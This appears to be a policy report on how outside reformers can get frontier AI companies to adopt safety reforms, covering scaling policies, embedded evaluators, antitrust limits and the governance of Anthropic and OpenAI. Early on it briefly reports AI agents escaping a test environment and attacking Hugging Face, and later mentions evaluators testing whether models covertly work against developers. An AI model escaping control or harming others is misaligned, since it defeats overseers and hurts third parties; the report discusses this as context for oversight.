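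When a rival has already adopted a reform, refusing it is more conspicuous, and executives can see that it did not ruin the company that went first. A government's invitation adds a set date and public attention. At the White House's invitation, seven companies pledged in July 2023 to test models for cybersecurity and biological risks and to share safety findings with each other. But Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found nothing in the pledge on how test results would affect a decision to release a model. The pledge also gave no rule for when a company should let the public download a model, which the signatories disagreed about. Since every invited company has to accept the text, the most reluctant one has a lot of influence over it.

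Incidents work differently, because they can change what executives themselves believe. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei said he was proposing a slowdown because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to them. It was still causing OpenAI trouble in November, when California's attorney general cited it in a lawsuit as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

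### Responsible scaling policies, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet matching safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was meanwhile developing a general framework for such commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and credited ARC Evals' framework with inspiring it. Anthropic describes the policy as the first of its kind.

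As in later safety frameworks, the safeguards depend on test results. Anthropic must have stronger protections in place before releasing a model that could, for example, substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A company could accept this policy more easily than an immediate slowdown, because adopting it would not delay any current product. The policy would become a burden only if a later model reached one of the thresholds.

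A company thus adopted ARC Evals' central idea about six months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic was slower to grant independent checks. METR tried out evaluations of Anthropic's models, but under confidentiality agreements and without the access it needed to do them properly. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic promised to seek comments from outside experts, which is much less than an audit. Outside evaluators did not get employee-like access until October 2026, more than three and a half years after the first announcement.

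OpenAI published its own framework before the end of 2023. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all done so by the time that summit opened in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published its framework. Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety plans by then. The timing suggests that the summit deadline influenced the later companies more than Anthropic's example did. Some developers have since weakened their policies, and several legislatures have legally required developers to publish them.

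### The Right to Warn letter, 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The news site Vox reported this in May 2024. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would remove the terms from its standard departure papers and release most former employees from them.

The Right to Warn letter followed in June. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. They asked AI companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they also wanted protection from retaliation.

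The letter therefore can't have caused OpenAI's retreat, although people often mention the two together. OpenAI gave way after press coverage and anger among its staff. The concession required almost no money or time, and it left the larger problem in place. The signatories complained in June that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from taking their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. An employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but might still break a contract by disclosing test results as evidence. The first frontier AI law requiring companies to protect such reports, California's, took effect in January 2026, 19 months after the letter.

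### Pacing the Frontier and the embedded evaluators, 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). About a quarter of them signed anonymously, according to a copy of the signature list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day, 1,224 employees had signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

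This employees' letter was unusual because some company leaders signed it. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government only for the means to slow down if necessary, and no company had to change anything.

Amodei's essay, published 46 days later, did contain a commitment. Under his plan, embedded evaluators would verify that a developer follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but did not say what his company would do.

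The evaluators then made their own demands. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access.

Anthropic granted much of this to METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. The company has three levels of access. At the lowest, where SecureBio started, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the METR team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

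OpenAI announced its program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise. The four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each have a specific task. Apollo, for instance, examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

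| Element | Amodei's proposal, September | METR at Anthropic, October | OpenAI's pilot, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, models and training | Risks, incidents and company practices | A specific task for each assessor |
| Access | Ongoing and employee-like | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI and the assessor agree the task needs |
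| Off limits | Not specified | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Talking to staff | Not specified | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement unless it has pre-approved the employee |
| Publication | No editorial control by the company | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

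In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, where they could learn what employees tell each other about a problem. She also thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

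Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an assessor with one task, a six-week pilot and a list of approved contacts does not have employee-like access, however useful the work may be. OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and the accord's wording on outside assessment is loose enough for the pilot to satisfy it.

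### What antitrust law allows

Coordinating a slowdown is legally harder than admitting evaluators. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to limit output is a classic example. OpenAI can hold back a model for three months on its own without making such an agreement, but if it and Google agree to hold back their models, a plaintiff can argue that they have restricted output, even if their motive was safety. Communicating through a nonprofit would not necessarily help, because a court can infer an agreement from messages that pass through a third party.

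Six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged pact to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The post, which Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT, describes the lack of measurable harm to consumers so far as the weakest part of the case.

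Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a real safety pact. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and increase output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their position by talking about slowing down. He says they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any release delays as a side effect.

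Joint protocols can also lead to fines. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard should therefore leave each member free to exceed it.

Several legal ways around the problem are available or under discussion:

- Each company can act alone. Embedded evaluators, audits and whistleblower policies don't restrict output, so a reformer can ask for them company by company.
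- Companies can share technical safety information. A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took this approach to cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers it a useful model, but not one that clearly covers agreements about release dates or the pace of development.
- They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask in advance whether it would object. A favorable letter doesn't stop private lawsuits, however.
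- They can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and can spare participants from triple damages. Holland & Knight says that it offers only partial protection. A pact to do less research fits poorly under a law meant to encourage it.
- Congress can grant an exemption, or set the pace itself. A statutory speed limit on every developer would not require any agreement between competitors.

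Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's phrase, and he suspects the largest companies of wanting protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Former FTC chair Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, see no need for an exemption. Kanter's reason is that the law already permits genuine safety work.

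Kanter's argument is persuasive for sharing test methods or information about attacks. It is less convincing for an agreement to delay more capable models, because a plaintiff would challenge the delay itself. Until an agency or court gives a clearer answer, reformers who ask executives to slow down together can expect the companies' lawyers to object, sometimes sincerely and sometimes because it is convenient.

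### Do companies accept only what costs them little?

All three adoptions partly support this objection. Most of the burden of responsible scaling policies falls in the future. OpenAI dropped contract terms that had become an embarrassment but did not give staff a general right to disclose risks. When employee-like access threatened trade secrets, OpenAI offered something narrower. Google kept its promise on weapons until its executives thought it was hurting the company too much.

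But companies do sometimes act against their commercial interests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight, although its competitors had not agreed to do the same. Anthropic let METR examine sensitive internal data and interview its researchers for a separate study of how fast its models were improving. METR published the results on November 5, the same month Anthropic planned to go public. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for slower progress.

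It did not show that Anthropic had broken its promise, because admitting evaluators was the only step Amodei had committed the company to taking alone. Anthropic also limited what METR could publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't check how much of the redacted material fits either one.

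The objection is therefore too strong. Executives have accepted bad publicity, delays and outsiders on site, particularly after a serious incident. They have been much less willing to give up control over future decisions. OpenAI could end its pause when it chose, and neither company has given embedded evaluators the power to stop a release. A reformer who wants an outsider to have that power will probably need the company's directors to grant it or a legislature to impose it.

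## Persuading directors and trustees

A company's board of directors can require executives to do things they would rather not do. The directors appoint the chief executive, and by majority vote they can require management to get their approval before it trains or releases a model. Shareholders elect the directors at most companies, but a trust elects some of Anthropic's and a nonprofit foundation elects OpenAI's, so reformers may try to convince the trustees or the foundation. At Anthropic, several more steps are needed to change a policy after a trustee is convinced. Many of them depend on the company's founders, according to the prospectus that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

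### What Anthropic's trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees. It owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It can't order the company to adopt a policy or hold back a model, and it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The board can do all of these things.

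The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to object. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving risks from AI, though the leaders may ignore the advice.

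Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four in office in October: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. The first trustees, whom Anthropic's board chose in 2023, included the founder of an AI safety research center, but none of these four comes from that field. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anyone who writes to these trustees should therefore explain how a model could do harm during training, before its release, because they may never have had to think about that.

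The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the expert report behind California's frontier AI law, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He is now one of the executives the trust exists to check. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic later have a reason not to annoy its management, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was soft on the company as a trustee. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would remove most of that incentive. Reformers could also suggest a good candidate for the vacant seat to the remaining trustees, which may achieve more than sending them a proposal.

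### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon; the company's charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
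| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

The founders' 50.1 percent does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. Each of the seven co-founders in Founder LLC has one vote, so Dario Amodei cannot decide alone how it votes, but any four members can, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

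Public shareholders will have almost no say in running Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says they will have "zero voice", but they could decide a question on which the founders are deadlocked, though reformers shouldn't plan around that. If the founders fail to reach a majority among themselves, their share generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

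The founders' share eventually expires. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The trust would then keep its right to appoint directors and would probably become the most powerful voter in the company. Until then, the trust and the founders share control of the board.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how the seven seats work under the filing. The names below come from loops and are as of October 7, six weeks before the shares began trading.

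| Seats | Who fills them | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| Three | Shareholders generally, so in practice the founders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
| One | The trust nominates; the board's nominating committee must consent | Vacant |

The trust can be sure of only three of the seven board seats. News reports often say that it controls a majority, and the seventh director does formally count as one of its four, but the nominating committee must agree before that person can join the board and before the trust can remove them. Before the listing, according to loops, the trust elected all four directors without needing anyone's consent, so the new rule weakened its most important power, that of choosing a majority of the board.

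Founders are expected to control Anthropic's nominating committee. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. Because the trust has a formal majority, the rules allow a founder to help veto the trust's fourth director.

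The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both, so the committee is the natural place to take a safety proposal.

### From a memo to a board resolution

Suppose a reformer wants Anthropic's board to create a committee that must approve every high-risk training run before it starts. The reformer defines "high-risk" as any run that will use more than twice the computing power of the company's largest earlier run, or that trains AI agents with access to the open internet. After a trustee receives the proposal, it could reach a board vote in six steps, and someone can stop it at each step.

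1. The reformer sends a trustee a two-page memo with a draft resolution attached. The trustee has no obligation to reply and may simply forward it to management, which could end the matter. An introduction from someone the trustee already trusts will help more than a longer memo.

2. The trustee raises it with the others. They may consider it too close to daily management, since Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The reply is in the same announcement, which gives making sure that leaders carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks as an example of the trust's proper work.

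3. The trustees ask a director to sponsor the proposal, because they have no vote on the board themselves. Liddell or Narasimhan would be the obvious choice. Either could refuse. A director's legal duties run to the company and its shareholders, and a director who just followed the trustees' instructions would breach them.

4. The safety and risk committee studies the proposal with help from management. Executives know which planned runs would meet the definition and what a week's delay would cost, so they have a great deal of influence at this stage. They might accept the committee in principle and suggest raising the threshold from twice the computing power to ten times, which no planned run would reach. Because the committee has two members, a single doubtful one can also prevent it from making a recommendation.

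5. The board votes. With all seven directors present, the proposal needs four votes, and the trust's own three directors are one short. They must win over the seventh director or one of the three whom the founders can replace. While the seventh seat is empty, the vote could end three to three. Under the rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei might end up deciding whether a committee may overrule him.

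6. Management carries out the resolution. It could still defeat the purpose by classifying a dangerous run as routine, or by asking for an exemption whenever a competitor is about to release something. The board can also abolish the committee later by the same majority that created it. Writing the committee into the company's charter would make it more durable, but a charter amendment generally needs a shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1 percent.

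If the board refuses, the trust can replace the three directors it appoints. The replacements would still need a fourth vote, so the threat mainly influences directors who want to keep their seats. Replacing them would also be a drastic response to one lost vote, and trustees would probably do it only after the board had refused several serious requests.

The reformer can deal with some of these problems in the draft. This wording is an illustration:

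> The Board establishes a Training Review Committee of three directors, none of whom is an employee of the Company. The Company will not begin a training run that meets the definition in Schedule A until the Committee has approved it in writing. Management will send the Committee its risk assessment at least ten business days before the planned start. Each quarter, the Chief Safety Officer will give the Committee a list of all runs that came within 25 percent of the threshold. The full Board may overrule the Committee by a recorded vote. If the Board overrules, amends or dissolves the Committee, it will send its reasons to the Long-Term Benefit Trust within two business days.

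The quarterly list makes it harder to keep runs just below the threshold. The last sentence leaves the board free to change its mind, which directors will insist on, but it means the trustees see the board's reasons. Only the trustees can remove some of those directors, and they can't use that power well if they learn about a decision from the newspapers.

### Is the trust powerless?

In an essay published before the prospectus, AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental structure and said the required supermajorities would increase as the trust gained power, but it did not publish the thresholds. AI Lab Watch concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the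 trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The part of that worry about commercial investors now looks out of date. The obvious danger in 2023 was that they would overrule the trustees as soon as safety cost them money. Google and Amazon now hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, and the public cannot outvote the founders, so impatient investors would struggle to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes.

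Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Class E shares give employees votes on special matters, roughly in proportion to the shares each has pledged to charity. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and suspected that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

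A power can still be useful when others can override it with broad agreement. Congress can override a president's veto, for example, but most vetoes stand. Founders trying to overrule Anthropic's trust would have to do so publicly and with the support of thousands of employees, many of whom joined because of the company's reputation for safety. That would deter the founders if the trustees had the better case, but much less if the trustees were threatening a popular chief executive or the value of everyone's shares.

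The shared seventh seat is a more serious weakness, because the founders can use it without overriding anything. If they withhold consent, the trust is left with half of a six-member board. The trust has already lost its majority to a vacancy, without any dispute. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's progress, dates its first board majority to April 14, 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in October. The trust's appointees thus made up a majority of the sitting board for less than seven weeks. They were not a majority in February, when Anthropic loosened its scaling policy.

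The trustees are also much better insulated from Anthropic's finances than the directors are. Hastings holds shares worth roughly $780,000 at the offering price of $83, a small sum for a billionaire. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, before the offering, a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, and that the prospectus disclosed a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. Such holdings are normal for directors, and many investors prefer them. But a director with money in the company may find it harder to vote for a six-month delay than a trustee with none.

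The trust's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. Neither Kahn nor loops describes a policy, a release or a training run that trustees changed, and Anthropic's announcements about the trust concern who has joined it. Trustees may have persuaded executives in private without outsiders hearing of it. Still, a reformer can't point to a case in which the trust made Anthropic do something its founders opposed. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, thinks the trust can hold the company accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

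On this evidence, the trust is a useful ally when the founders are undecided. It can put a proposal before the board through directors who will take it seriously, and it makes outright refusal more awkward. It probably can't get a reform adopted if the founders are united against it.

### What public benefit status permits, and who can sue

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns with the company's stated public purpose and consider the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Executives who dislike a reform sometimes argue that directors owe it to shareholders to reject anything that costs money, but this is wrong at such a company. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of this purpose. Its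 directors could therefore approve the training committee knowing that it would reduce profits.

Directors could also reject a proposed reform. The law lets them decide how to balance competing interests, and a court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. If a model harmed a town's water supply, the residents could sue over the damage, but not over the board's failure to pursue the company's stated purpose.

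Only shareholders can bring that claim, and the listing has made it far easier for them to qualify. While Anthropic was private, they needed to hold 2 percent of the stock between them, or about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At the offering price that is about 24,100 shares, which a small pension fund or a group of wealthy individuals could buy. The same shareholders may also be able to enforce the trust agreement, which reportedly gives that right to Anthropic and to stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

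Winning a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. Courts have rarely applied these rules to a very large company, and the test favors the directors. A lawsuit might still force the company to hand over board minutes and emails, and the threat of one could get directors to record why they turned down a safety proposal.

A different duty gives reformers a better argument, and it applies to ordinary Delaware corporations too. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Such claims rarely succeed, but boards' lawyers know the Blue Bell case. Reformers can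 truthfully tell a cautious director that a committee to review dangerous training runs would give the board good protection against a similar suit, as well as protecting the public.

### OpenAI, where directors had the power and lost

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, so no shareholder could vote the directors out. Four of the six directors made the decision and announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details.

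More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, also signed. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors soon left the board.

The directors lost, though nobody had legally overruled them, because the staff could leave for Microsoft and the board would then have controlled very little. The directors had also given employees no reason to side with them, when many were about to sell shares at a high price. The same could happen at Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and competitors that would gladly hire them.

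The episode is less informative about ordinary safety reforms than people often suppose. WilmerHale, a law firm that later investigated, found that Altman's dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Asking for a training committee threatens far fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive. Even so, directors who expect a fight should have their reasons in writing and some respected technical staff on their side before they vote.

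OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. Some of these powers come from conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained in October 2025. Both states supervise charities, so either attorney general could have sued to stop OpenAI from turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation.

The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require changes to safety practices and halt the release of a model, even if the model passes the tests in OpenAI's own framework. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

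| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | Three of seven alone; a fourth with consent | All |
| Direct power over a model | None | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| What directors weigh on safety questions | Profits, affected people and the public purpose | The mission only |
| Financial stake in the company | None | About 26 percent at the restructuring |
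| Overlap with the company's board | None | All but one Foundation director at the restructuring |
| Outside enforcer | Some shareholders | Two attorneys general |

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is the main reason to doubt that its arrangement works as well as it looks. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation had considered overruling the company, most of the people deciding, including Altman, would have just made the original decision as company directors. Anthropic's trustees have less power, but they have not already voted on the matters they review.

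For the training committee, though, OpenAI would be the easier place to start. Its safety committee already oversees how the company develops and releases models, so the reformer could ask Kolter and his colleagues to use their existing authority rather than persuade a board to create a new body. If they declined, the reformer could write next to the attorneys general, who have an agreement with OpenAI but no equivalent one with Anthropic.

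Private individuals have had less success holding OpenAI to its purpose. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over what he considered a betrayal of its original nonprofit mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal court dismissed the case in May 2026 after a weeks-long trial, and that Musk said he would appeal.

### Shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

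Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have no trust or foundation above them. An outsider can reach their directors by buying stock and submitting a proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. The company may try to exclude the proposal. Most proposals that reach a vote are only requests, so the directors may decline to act even if a majority votes in favor.

At Meta and Alphabet, it is nearly impossible for a shareholder proposal to win a majority if the founders oppose it. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. The proposal received about 21 percent of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023, and less than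 a fifth at Alphabet and Meta in 2024. Because the founders' votes count against such a proposal, support among other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta was much higher than these totals.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so large investment funds could pass a shareholder proposal there. A reformer with time for only one campaign should choose Microsoft and talk to the funds' voting teams well before the shareholder meeting.

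Shareholder votes that fail can also leave a useful record, because directors who have received the same warning several years running will find it hard to claim later that nobody told them. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The votes did not change Meta's policy at the time, and there is no sign that they caused the settlement.

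## How well companies keep voluntary commitments

A company that adopts a reform voluntarily may later neglect it quietly or withdraw it openly. Neglect is hard for outsiders to detect because most of the evidence about a company's conduct comes from the company itself. The best-documented withdrawal is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

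Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether their own publications showed that they had kept their commitments.

The commitments are broad, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They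 agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent (4 points).

The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains much of the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for everyone else. The two gaps largely overlap because all six Forum members were among the original seven. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent,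 below the later group's average.

Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent. Half of the 16 companies don't make models that produce either, and many of those got the points automatically. The eight that do make them still averaged 84 percent, more than on any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this topic as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but the individual scores they describe fit 17 percent. The second-lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government.

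### What public documents can and can't show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report to the public. A company that guarded its weights extremely well but, for security reasons, published nothing about how it did so would score zero out of three. A competitor that described three modest measures on its website could score three out of three, even though its weights might be much easier to steal.

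The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A score also can't show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangerous abilities even if the White House hadn't invited it to sign. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing what each company was doing before July 2023 and, ideally, comparing the signatories with similar companies that never signed. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory that never built one had arguably promised very little.

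The 53 percent average is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of bad faith. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Reformers could write that deadline into the pledge, though the 2026 White House accord does not include it.

### The Seoul commitments and the missing reports

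The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the 20 signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

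Eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework when that paper appeared in November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had already counted 12 companies with frameworks in May, so the companies without one then apparently still had none in November. More than half of the existing frameworks dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

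xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months, and TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the date had passed without one. The final version came out that August.

Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder than checking whether it has published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The grades were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They are more concerned that the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. An outside compliance review would help, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission one.

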